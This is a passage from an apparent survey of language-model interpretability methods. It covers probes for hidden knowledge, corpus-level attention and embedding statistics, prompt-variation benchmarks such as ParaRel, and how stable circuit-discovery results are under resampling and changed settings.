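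The general direction was readable but not useful for controlling the model. When Ying and colleagues changed Llama 3.1 8B along directions specific to one kind of truth, the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one rose by about 5% on average. When they used the general direction, the odds fell by about 7%. Both effects are small, and the test covered only factual questions, but the results suggest that a direction can be good for detecting falsehoods even if the model doesn't rely on it.

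### Facts that models encode but do not state

Some researchers use probes to argue that models know more than they say. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each made up of a right and a wrong answer, in which the right one gets the higher score:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

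The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe on its internal vectors. If the probe gives a higher $K$ than any score based on the output, Gekhman and colleagues call the difference hidden knowledge.

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B gave a probability of 0.76 to "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. Pairing each of the two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The output probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of them, so $K$ was 0.375. Asking the model whether each answer was true raised $K$ to 0.625. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly and put "Volvo Buses" first, an answer the model never produced in 1,000 attempts.

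Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 generated raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. The gain was small partly because the generated answers often did not include the right one.

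In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) question how much of this kind of knowledge is hidden. They ran the logic test described at the start of this section, in which Qwen3-0.6B had to judge whether a conclusion followed from its premises. A probe tested on new logical structures had an AUROC of 0.96, but the difference between the model's own scores for YES and NO had an AUROC of 0.89.

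The model always answered YES because its scores were shifted toward YES. For example, the YES score might exceed the NO score by 3.4 for a typical valid conclusion and by 2.5 for an invalid one. The valid conclusion scores higher, but both differences are above 0, so the model answers YES to both. Moving the threshold from 0 to about 2.9 raised the real model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Including four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to 0.008.

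Only part of the probe's success reflected logic. It still scored 0.82 without the premises, because many false conclusions sounded implausible on their own. When the false conclusions used the same words in different roles, the probe scored 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them. So the model did compute something about validity, but the main reported score overstates how much.

A shifted threshold cannot explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, because $K$ depends only on ranking, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking. A finding by Villuri and colleagues is more relevant. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. The answers in *Inside-Out* are short names, which offer fewer such clues, but a baseline using these features would strengthen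 the case for hidden knowledge.

### Knowing a fact in every form

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, define both encoding and knowing by what models answer, so they can study models whose internal vectors are not public. If $g(q)$ is the share of a model's gradable answers to question $q$ that are correct, then for a fact $f$

$$\text{encodes } f:\ \exists q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows } f:\ \forall q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

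$E_f$ contains two tasks that give the model the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact, and the model needs to pass only one of them. $Q_f$ contains four questions without the passage, and the model has to pass them all. Two ask where Oasis played their first gig, and the other two reverse the direction by asking who first played at the Boardwalk.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts but could not recall 25% to 33% without first generating intermediate reasoning. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task would encode 99% of facts ($1 - 0.1^2$) but know only 66% ($0.9^4$). The passage may also help a model guess a fact it has not stored.

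But the failures were concentrated in rarely visited topics and in questions that reversed the order of the source text. When models could choose from a list of answers, they did no worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, so they could often recognise a name that they failed to produce. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models encoded but did not directly know. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some knowledge that seems to be available only through a probe may also be recoverable with the right prompt.

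## Methods that summarise a model over many inputs

Batch-level methods compute one summary of a model over many inputs. Some describe the model by counting attention patterns or scoring embeddings, while others measure what it can answer by testing it on many questions. Calderon and colleagues could separate encoding a fact from knowing it only because they asked about each of 2,150 facts in several ways. To test what a component causes, researchers have to change it, as in ablation and activation patching, and average the effect over a dataset.

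### What one example can establish

Suppose a researcher looks through the maps of all 144 heads in the smaller BERT, and each head has an independent 1% chance of showing a pleasing pattern by accident. The probability that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - 0.99^{144} \approx 0.76$$

The researcher would therefore probably find a striking map even if no head did anything of the kind. Among the 16,128 heads of Llama 3.1 405B, the researcher should expect about 161 such maps by chance. Clark and colleagues found that heads in the same layer often behave alike, so heads are not really independent. This changes the 76% chance of finding at least one such map, but not the expected number. One remedy is to accept a pattern only if its probability of arising by chance is below 0.05/144, or about 0.035%. This keeps the risk of any false discovery below 5%, whether or not the heads are independent.

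The same problem arises when researchers search through embeddings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study that used standard statistics and found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper ran 300 film-review sentences through an untrained BERT with random weights, then correlated each sentence's sentiment with the principal components of the vectors at each layer. Several correlations were statistically significant at the 5% level. The paper deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, and according to the paper, these correlations would probably not survive such a correction.

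A probe also predicted sentiment from the random network with some success, probably because even random layers preserve information about which words are in a sentence. Correcting for the number of tests cannot remove this effect because it is real, even though it does not come from training. The paper therefore recommends running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network as well.

Another calculation applies to rules that seem to have no exceptions. If a rule fails on a share $p$ of inputs, the probability that $n$ randomly drawn inputs contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the sample at 95% confidence:

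$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works for large samples because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Random inputs without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A rule that holds on one randomly chosen example could still fail 95% of the time, and an example chosen because it looked good puts no limit on the failure rate.

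Even a fairly large sample can miss a real exception. The line-width head that Luger and colleagues studied failed on 13 of the 1,000 years they expected it to cover. A random sample of 100 of those years would have missed all 13 about a quarter of the time. The limit also holds only for the population the inputs came from. Testing a rule on a thousand Wikipedia sentences doesn't show how often it fails on computer code.

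### Counting attention over a corpus

The simplest batch-level method is to count the heads that show a given attention pattern, rather than read attention maps. In BERT, for example, Clark and colleagues found four heads that on average put more than half of their weight on the previous token, and five that put more than half on the next token.

They also tested each head on grammatical relations, using *Wall Street Journal* articles in which linguists had marked which word each word depends on. For every word, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction, then calculated how often the predictions were correct. They tested both directions, from the dependent word to the word it depends on and the reverse. For comparison, they found the best rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word or the one two places back.

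| Relation | Example | Best head | Best fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner to noun | "the" to "cat" | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to verb | "milk" to "drank" | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary to verb | "was" to "sold" | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Subject to verb | "cat" to "sleeps" | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | "stock" to "market" | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | | 34.5% | 26.3% |

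The 70.4% for nouns that modify other nouns is no evidence that the head follows grammar, because always choosing the next word does just as well, as the last column shows. The same head was also the best one for passive auxiliaries, where it scored twice as high as the next-word rule, so it must do more than look one word ahead.

Each figure in the table is the best result from 144 heads and two directions, so luck probably inflates it a little. This inflation could easily explain a lead of 0.2 points, but not one of more than 40.

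No single head did well on grammar as a whole, so Clark and colleagues trained a probe on the attention weights of all the heads, together with ordinary word vectors. The probe found the right word 77% of the time. It did much better than a version that used attention from a BERT whose layers had random weights, so most of the result reflects something BERT had learned. The information about grammar is spread over many heads, and one map shows only part of it.

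Researchers can also score attention heads on tasks that depend on meaning. One head correctly linked a mention of a person or thing to an earlier mention of the same person or thing in 65% of cases. Choosing an earlier mention with the same main word was correct in 52% of cases, and a small system of hand-written rules was correct in 69%.

These counts avoid the problem of selected examples, but attention weights still have their other weaknesses. A head that attends from objects to verbs 87% of the time may still copy little information from the verbs, or later layers may not use the information it copies.

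The induction score that Luger and colleagues use to search for heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 is a count of the same kind. In "the cat sat while the cat", an induction head would attend from the second "cat" to "sat". If $P$ is the set of all such pairs in a corpus, the score is the head's average weight on them:

$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,P} \alpha_{ij}$$

If three pairs have weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the score is 0.6. An earlier version of the measure used repeated strings of random tokens, but this one uses ordinary text, so it reflects what the head does on such text.

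The score helped the researchers find induction heads in all parts of the model. But a score like this detects only the pattern its designer defined. This one counts exact repetitions, so it misses looser matches such as rhymes. It also misses heads that match words with their translations or opposites, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another.

### Queries and keys from many sentences in one plot

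After their interviews with researchers, Yeh and colleagues built AttentionViz for people who don't yet know what to count. For a given head, it computes the query and key of every token in 200 sentences and plots them together as about 10,000 dots. A query and a key are meant to lie close together when the head would give that pair a high score. A grid shows the plots for all 144 heads of BERT or GPT-2 at once.

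Queries and keys often lie in different regions, so the tool first moves them closer together without changing attention. Adding the same vector to every key shifts all of each query's scores by the same amount, which doesn't change the weights after softmax. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do scores of 5 and 4. The tool also multiplies all queries by a constant and divides all keys by it, which leaves every score unchanged. After these steps, the rank correlation between distance and score averaged −0.94 in BERT and −0.79 in GPT-2, so closer pairs generally had higher scores.

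Certain shapes corresponded to certain kinds of attention. In BERT, spirals indicated heads that attend to the next token. Yeh and colleagues confirmed this by colouring the dots by position and reading maps of single sentences. Plots in which queries and keys overlapped came from heads that attend to the same word. The shapes were mostly stable across datasets, but one layered pattern in BERT's later layers appeared only with a dataset of sentence pairs, so a researcher who used only ordinary sentences would have missed it.

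The tool also revealed a difference between query and key lengths that nobody had been looking for. In GPT-2, queries were shorter than keys by an average of 4.59 units, while in BERT they were longer by 0.41. None of the experts who saw this could explain it. A later paper by other researchers identified uncontrolled growth in query and key lengths as a cause of unstable training.

AttentionViz lets users look at many sentences at once, but it has the problems of embedding plots. The correlations above compare scores with cosine distances between the vectors, but the user sees distances on the page, after t-SNE, UMAP or PCA has distorted them. One expert who admired the spirals asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" The plot also places queries and keys from different sentences side by side, although a head can only connect tokens within one text. Like an ordinary attention map,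 it leaves out the value vectors. Yeh and colleagues present the tool as one for exploration and leave testing hypotheses to future versions.

### Scoring how context changes embeddings

A corpus-wide score can avoid the projection by using the full vectors. Sevastjanova, Kalouli and colleagues (2022), in *LMFingerprints*, scored every layer of six language models on 800 sentences, mostly from news. One of their measures, which Ethayarajh had introduced in 2019, is the average cosine similarity of a word with itself across contexts. If a word occurs $n$ times and $h_\ell^{(i)}$ is its vector at layer $\ell$ in the $i$-th occurrence, then

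$$\text{self-similarity}_\ell = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos\!\left(h_\ell^{(i)},\, h_\ell^{(j)}\right)$$

If a word occurs three times and the three pairs of its vectors have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, its self-similarity is their average, 0.7. A lower value means context changes the vector more.

Other scores are based on each vector's ten nearest neighbours, excluding other occurrences of the same word. For example, they measure how often the neighbours share the word's part of speech or come from the same sentence.

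Context had little effect on how BERT represented numbers. Even in the upper layers, the nearest neighbours of a year were other numbers. Its representations of function words changed far more. In the early layers, "a" was close to words with a similar function, but in the upper layers its neighbours were often nouns and verbs from its own sentence. Sevastjanova and colleagues suggest that researchers may be wrong to dismiss an explanation because it gives weight to words like "a", though they say this needs further experiments.

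In the phrase "New York city", the upper layers of BERT placed "York" near "New" and "city", while GPT-2 placed it near "Jersey", "Angeles" and "Francisco". An embedding plot of the same sentences could therefore group words by sentence for BERT and by type for GPT-2.

Scores like these can add evidence where probing results conflict. One group of researchers found that probes identified parts of speech best from BERT's first layers, while another group got the best results from the middle layers. In *LMFingerprints*, neighbours most often shared a part of speech in layers 3 and 4, which is closer to the first group's result.

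The main display in *LMFingerprints* shows only how the layers rank on each score. Layers with values of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 would look the same as layers with 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so users have to open a separate chart to see whether the differences are large enough to matter. Comparing models by cosine similarity is also risky, because GPT-2's vectors lie in a narrow cone, which makes their self-similarity high even if context matters. *LMFingerprints* also doesn't change the vectors to test whether the models use the information that the scores locate.

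### Counting features in what models write

Newer methods count sparse-autoencoder features over large collections of text. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) run each document through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record which of about 61,500 labelled features are active anywhere in the document. They then compare collections by the share of documents that activate each feature. For example, if a feature is active in 300 of 1,000 replies from one model and in at most 100 of 1,000 from any other, the difference is at least 20 percentage points. If that difference is among the largest, the feature is a candidate for what distinguishes that model.

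Feature labels are often wrong or vague, so Jiang and colleagues relabelled the 200 features with the largest differences. They then used one language model to turn these into at most ten hypotheses and another to check every reply for each proposed property. On 1,000 chat prompts, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models and invited further interaction 46 points more often. Differences this large over 1,000 prompts are much too big to be sampling error, even after a search through 61,500 features, but they could change with other kinds of prompt.

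The method also revealed trends across five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. Each generation gave more answers that acknowledged trade-offs than the last, and from GPT-4.1 on, the models began to offer personalised follow-ups. Asking language models directly to compare the replies cost two to eight times as much and revealed smaller differences on average.

The features come from the model that reads the text, not the one that wrote it. Researchers can therefore study models whose internals are secret, but the counts describe only what those models write. Grok-4 may clarify ambiguities because of its training, its instructions or something else, and the method cannot distinguish these causes. It can also miss any property for which the reading model has no feature. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to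 a model's own vectors. Its software agents run up to 500 prompts per category, such as French and German, through a small Gemma model by default, and pick out the features that mark each category.

Counting which features occur together can suggest a hypothesis to test on the model. In 10,000 training examples for Tulu-3, an open model, Jiang and colleagues found that features for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with features for hope in the answers, because many solutions ended with "I hope it is correct". To test whether this correlation had affected the model, they wrote new prompts that varied one property at a time. They found that it had. Tulu-3 used the phrase especially for problems that had several parts and involved a character, and sometimes even for programming questions. A version of Llama built on the same base model never used it.

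### Many prompts instead of one

Researchers can also study what a model knows by varying the prompt. Coscia and Endert (2024), in *KnowledgeVIS*, argue that a single prompt gives "limited understanding" of the association a model is making, and that separate prompts can produce contradictory answers. In their tool, a user writes a fill-in-the-blank sentence template and a list of subjects to insert, then sees the model's most likely words for every version side by side, grouped by meaning.

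One comparison tested two biomedical models on questions about medical treatment. SciBERT gave consistent answers when the key terms changed, but switched from "recommended" to "not" when the sentence was rephrased. PubMedBERT's answers depended on single words. Even when other phrases changed, it completed sentences about "long" treatments with words such as "expensive" and "dangerous", and sentences about "short" ones with "safe" and "convenient". A user who tried only one of these prompts would have seen a reasonable medical opinion.

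Six academic language researchers tried the tool and discussed it in interviews. One used the template "The [subject] ate the ___" and found that general-purpose models correctly filled in singular or plural foods but predicted that both cows and wolves eat meat. Another put different fruits into the saying about an apple a day and got words like "gospel" and "god" for common Western fruits, but "demons" and "plagues" for durians.

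All six found the tool useful, but Coscia and Endert did not measure whether it led them to more correct conclusions than another method would have. One worried that the scatter plot made spurious correlations stand out, and suggested requiring a minimum number of prompts. The tool comfortably displays about ten prompts at a time. Even if those ten were a random sample, a pattern that held for all of them could still fail in 26% of cases, and users choose the prompts themselves. The tool also works only with BERT-type models, which fill in blanks.

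ParaRel, a benchmark by Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, turns the comparison of wordings into a number. It contains 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as the one between a television series and its channel. "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" should have the same completion. For a fact with $n$ patterns, consistency is the share of pairs of patterns that produce the same answer:

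$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{pairs of patterns with the same answer}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

If a model answers "Showtime" to three patterns and "HBO" to a fourth, three of the six pairs of answers agree, so its consistency is 50%. Three of the four answers are right, but a user who chose the fourth pattern would think the model did not know the fact.

Elazar and colleagues restricted the models to answers that occur in the data for each relation, which makes the task easier. They measured consistency on the 31 relations that have one right answer. How much a model seemed to know depended heavily on how many wordings it had to get right:

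| Condition | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Right with at least one pattern | 65.7% | 56.2% |
| Right with the original pattern | 48.1% | 39.0% |
| Right with every pattern | 29.5% | 16.4% |
| Consistency | 61.1% | 52.1% |

If each fact were tested with one prompt, BERT-large would appear to know 48% of the facts. It answers correctly in every wording for fewer than a third of them, and in at least one wording for about two thirds. The two-thirds figure probably overstates what the model knows, because with eight or nine wordings and a short list of possible answers, it has several chances to guess correctly.

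Consistency alone does not measure knowledge, since a rule that always gives the most common answer for a relation is 100% consistent but right only 23% of the time. But BERT-large was more consistent on facts it got right with at least one pattern (65%) than on other facts (48%). *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) found a similar link between accuracy and consistency on reasoning questions. In RoBERTa models trained on between one million and about 30 billion tokens, both accuracy and consistency across paraphrases rose steadily with the amount of training text.

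The averages also hide large differences between relations. BERT-large's consistency averaged 61% with a standard deviation of 23 points, so the average is a poor guide to any one relation. These models are old, but Calderon and colleagues found that the form of the question still matters for newer ones.

Tests like ParaRel measure knowledge by behaviour, so they do not reveal which parts of the model produce the answer.

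### Averaging the effect of an intervention

To find out which components matter, researchers ablate a component on many inputs and average the results. Let $m(x_i)$ be some measure of the output on input $x_i$, such as the probability of the right answer, and let $m_{-c}(x_i)$ be the same measure with component $c$ removed. The mean effect over $n$ inputs is

$$\bar{E}_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\, m(x_i) - m_{-c}(x_i) \,\right]$$

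Here is an invented example with four inputs:

| Input | Probability of right answer | With the head removed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The mean effect is 0.15. Studying only input 2 would suggest that the head does nothing, while studying only input 4 would make it look more than twice as important as it is on average.

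The mean can mislead when effects differ in sign. If a head raises the probability of the right answer by 0.4 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 0.4 on the other half, its mean effect is 0, even though it changes the probability on every input. Also reporting the average size of the effect, here 0.4, would reveal this. For the copy-suppression head in GPT-2, the two averages were very different.

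Activation patching uses pairs of inputs. Take "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" as $x_i$ and "The Colosseum is in the city of" as $x'_i$, and let $m$ be the probability of "Paris". The researcher runs the model on the sentence about the Colosseum but replaces the component's activity with its activity on the sentence about the Eiffel Tower. The mean effect is

$$\bar{P}_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\, m(x'_i \text{ with } c \text{ from } x_i) - m(x'_i) \,\right]$$

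If the probability of "Paris" rises from 0.02 to 0.42, the effect for this pair is 0.40. The choice of pairs determines what the average can reveal. The correct answer to both sentences is a city, so a component that detects this does the same thing in both. Patching it therefore has no effect, even if the model could not answer without it. Pairing the first sentence with one whose answer is a year could reveal that component.

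Both averages give evidence about causes, which counts of attention weights or features cannot. But an effect of zero, even over millions of inputs, does not prove that a component is unused, because other components may compensate for its removal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls it overdetermination when several mechanisms could each produce the behaviour alone, and gives it as a main reason why causal methods can support several incompatible explanations.

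Intervening on every component of a large model over a large dataset takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use a descriptive method to choose where to look. One such method is a lens, which translates a model's internal vectors into scores for possible output words, showing how a prediction develops from layer to layer. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of trainable parameters in such lenses by up to 98.4%, which made it practical to attach them to attention layers, feed-forward networks and the residual stream throughout a model. They applied the lenses to detecting malicious instructions hidden in prompts, to questions that require combining several facts, and to toxic language.

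Analysis of the whole model showed that the components where a behaviour is most visible may not be those where an intervention changes it most. The most effective interventions were outside the attention heads that earlier lens studies had examined. A researcher who ablated only the heads where the behaviour was easiest to see could have missed the components with the largest effect, no matter how many inputs they averaged over.

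## How far results averaged over many inputs can be trusted

Using more inputs makes an average more precise, but it does not help if the result depends on the researcher's settings, mixes groups of inputs that the model handles differently, or fits several explanations equally well. Researchers have studied these problems most closely in circuit discovery, the search for a small set of components and connections that carries out one behaviour.

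### From mean effects to a circuit

Circuit discovery treats a model as a network whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward networks. Each connection carries one component's output to a later component, and the smallest GPT-2 has 32,491 of them. To score a connection, researchers pair an input such as "The book on the table" with a corrupted version, "The books on the table". They patch the connection with its activity on the corrupted input and measure how much the output changes. If $S_e(x_i, x'_i)$ is the effect of connection $e$ on pair $i$, the rest of the procedure is an average followed by a selection:

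$$\hat{\mu}_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_e(x_i, x'_i) \qquad\qquad \text{circuit} = \{\,e : |\hat{\mu}_e| \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest}\,\}$$

Some methods select connections using a threshold or more complicated rules. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that $\hat{\mu}_e$ only estimates the connection's mean effect over all the inputs of interest, so researchers should report how much the estimate would change with different data.

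Measuring each connection's effect exactly takes two runs of the model per input, or about 6.5 million runs to cover every connection in the smallest GPT-2 on 100 inputs. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects with edge attribution patching (EAP), which multiplies the change in a connection's activity by a gradient. EAP scores all the connections at once, with two forward passes and one backward pass per input.

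Méloux and colleagues computed both the exact effects of connections and their EAP scores for the smallest GPT-2. Across inputs, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect was typically about half its mean. The standard deviation of the EAP scores often exceeded their mean.

The average can be reliable despite such variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent inputs gives a standard error of 10% of the mean, and 10,000 inputs reduce it to 1%. Sampling error matters more when the averages are used to select connections for the circuit. Suppose two connections have true mean effects of 1.00 and 0.95, and only one can be included. The weaker one would rank higher more than a third of the time with 100 inputs, but almost never with 10,000. A large model has many connections with similar effects, so a modest error in the averages can change much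 of the circuit.

### Resampling the data

The bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on the particular inputs in a dataset. A researcher draws inputs at random from the dataset, returning each one before drawing the next, until the new dataset is as large as the original. Some inputs appear several times and others not at all. The researcher repeats the analysis on many such datasets and compares the results.

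Here is an invented example with four inputs and three connections, in which the circuit consists of the two connections with the largest means:

| Input | Connection A | Connection B | Connection C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The original circuit is A and B. If the bootstrap happens to draw inputs 2, 3, 3 and 4, the mean for B falls to 0.25 and the mean for C rises to 0.60, so the new circuit is A and C. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections in both circuits by the number in at least one:

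$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

The two circuits share one connection out of three, so their overlap is 0.33.

Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap datasets for each of eight combinations of model and task, and found the circuits with EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP. They also tested paraphrased prompts on five of these combinations. In the indirect-object task, the model must name the person John gives something to. In the greater-than task, it must complete a phrase like "from the year 1732 to 17" with a number above 32.

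| Model and task | Average overlap, resampled data | Average overlap, paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, greater-than | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, indirect object | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, indirect object | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2, indirect object | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, subject–verb agreement | 0.66 | – |
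| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, subject–verb agreement | 0.69 | – |
| GPT-2, subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | – |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.80 |

Two equal-sized circuits with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72% of their connections. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Only one of the eight combinations meets that standard.

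Oddly, rewording the prompts changed the circuits less than resampling them did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections vary with the sample while the general mechanism survives rewording. But the two tests seem to differ in other ways too. On the indirect-object task, the circuits for Llama 3.2 1B disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs in the bootstrap test and 16% in the paraphrasing test, so the gap between 0.56 and 0.80 is weak evidence about the effect of rewording itself.

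Some of the low overlaps also come from tiny circuits that reproduce the model badly. For the instruction-tuned Llama on the indirect-object task, circuits had between 3 and 12 connections, depending on the settings, and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs. Even if two circuits of seven connections share five of them, their overlap is only 0.56. Poor circuits do not explain all the low overlaps, because on the greater-than task the Llama circuits disagreed with the model on only about 21% of inputs and still had overlaps of 0.42 and 0.33.

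### Changing the settings

More data cannot correct for results that depend on the method's settings. In the instruction-tuned Llama, Méloux and colleagues changed two settings at once for the greater-than task. They combined scores across inputs with a median instead of a sum, and they replaced a connection's activity with its value on a corrupted input instead of an average. The two circuits had 28 and 10 connections and shared three, so the overlap fell to 0.086. The difference in size alone would have limited the overlap to 0.36. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, so accuracy is no reason to prefer either one.

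Together, 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2, found with many different settings, contained only 464 of the 32,491 connections, so the results were not completely arbitrary. But only seven connections appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

Better estimation can remove some of the instability. EAP-IG moves the input gradually from its corrupted version to its clean one and averages the gradient along the way. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) points out that this gives every step equal weight, even if the connection's activity changes in only some of them. Suppose a connection's activity stays the same in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 10, and rises by 1 in the second, where the gradient is 1. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient and gets 5.5. The paper's method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient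 by the change in its own step and gets $10 \times 0 + 1 \times 1 = 1$, which is the connection's actual contribution. Across separate samples of 1,000 inputs, CEAP circuits overlapped with each other about as much as EAP-IG circuits did, or more.

Another approach is to keep only the connections that survive many settings. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) analysed one prompt at a time in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using nine settings for discarding weak connections. The circuits from different settings had an average overlap of only about 0.33 to 0.35. In a patching test on 20 prompts, the components of the connections common to all nine settings produced 57% of the effect of all the candidate components together, compared with 20% for the same number of random components. The settings need to be chosen carefully, because if each is stricter than the last, the "consensus" is just the circuit from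 the strictest one. Parekh also notes that a connection can survive all the chosen settings and still fail under others.

Results can be very stable in some cases. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 between runs with different random seeds, but the runs were on image classifiers and used the same data each time.

### Different circuits with the same function

Low overlap may not mean that any of the circuits is wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input is 0 or 1, components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. If a researcher removes one component by setting it to 0, the output is still always right. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} therefore all reproduce the model perfectly, however many inputs are tested. Preferring the smallest circuit does not decide between {A} and {B} because they are the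 same size.

Intervening on the components does distinguish the candidate circuits. If the researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the full model outputs 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0. Only {A, B} predicts the results of all such interventions. In a large network, however, researchers rarely know in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidates.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether real models produce many equivalent circuits. They used a copying task in which the model is given five words and a target word, then ten distracting words, then the same five words again, and has to produce the target. The words came from four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, or from a control sample weighted by frequency. Using three datasets for each of these five conditions, they obtained 75 circuits across five Pythia models.

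The average overlap between circuits from different bands ranged from 0.37 in the largest model to 0.76 in the smallest. Circuits for rare words also tended to be larger, so it looked as if the models had partly separate mechanisms for rare and common words. Functional tests gave a different picture:

- A circuit found with one dataset worked as well on another dataset from the same band, with between 99.0% and 101.7% of its original accuracy. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections had appeared in all three circuits for a band.
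- Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in the four models above 70 million parameters.
- Connections found in only one condition improved accuracy in the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as in their own.

They also swapped internal vectors between inputs from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped vector at least 94% of the time, which is evidence that these models use the same internal code across bands. To check the tests, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer. In the six models that used different components for the two rules, the same procedure detected differences in both structure and function.

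Low overlap alone therefore does not show that a model uses different mechanisms, or that the search has failed to find anything real. But this result does not justify treating the connections in a single circuit as the explanation. In the four larger models, 52% to 79% of a circuit's connections were missing from at least one other circuit for the same band. The stricter core, which kept only the connections found in all five conditions, recovered 14% to 71% of performance. A researcher who ran the search once could not tell which connections belonged to the shared core.

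The result also may not carry over to other settings. The main task was simple copying, with a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, and the study did not test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component. The search method also differed from EAP-IG, which produced the unstable Llama circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues removed connections one by one, and for models above 160 million parameters, their circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy. EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2% to 15%, so some of the unstable Llama circuits may be poor approximations instead of equivalent alternatives.

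The scoring method can hide the difference between a good circuit and a poor one. When scoring a circuit, many studies keep every outgoing connection of its components, including those the search rejected. In the largest Pythia model, this raised the accuracy of the strict core by 85 percentage points.

### Groups that an average hides

If a head raises the score of the right answer by 1 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest, its mean effect is 0, and more data only makes this estimate more precise. With 10,000 inputs, the standard error is 0.01, and a researcher who repeated the analysis on bootstrap datasets would leave the head out of the circuit nearly every time.

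Pooling can also create a relationship that exists in none of the groups. Across all five Pythia models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between a circuit's relative size and the share of its connections that appeared in every condition, but the average correlation within individual models was 0.01. The pooled correlation came from differences between models, not between circuits in the same model.

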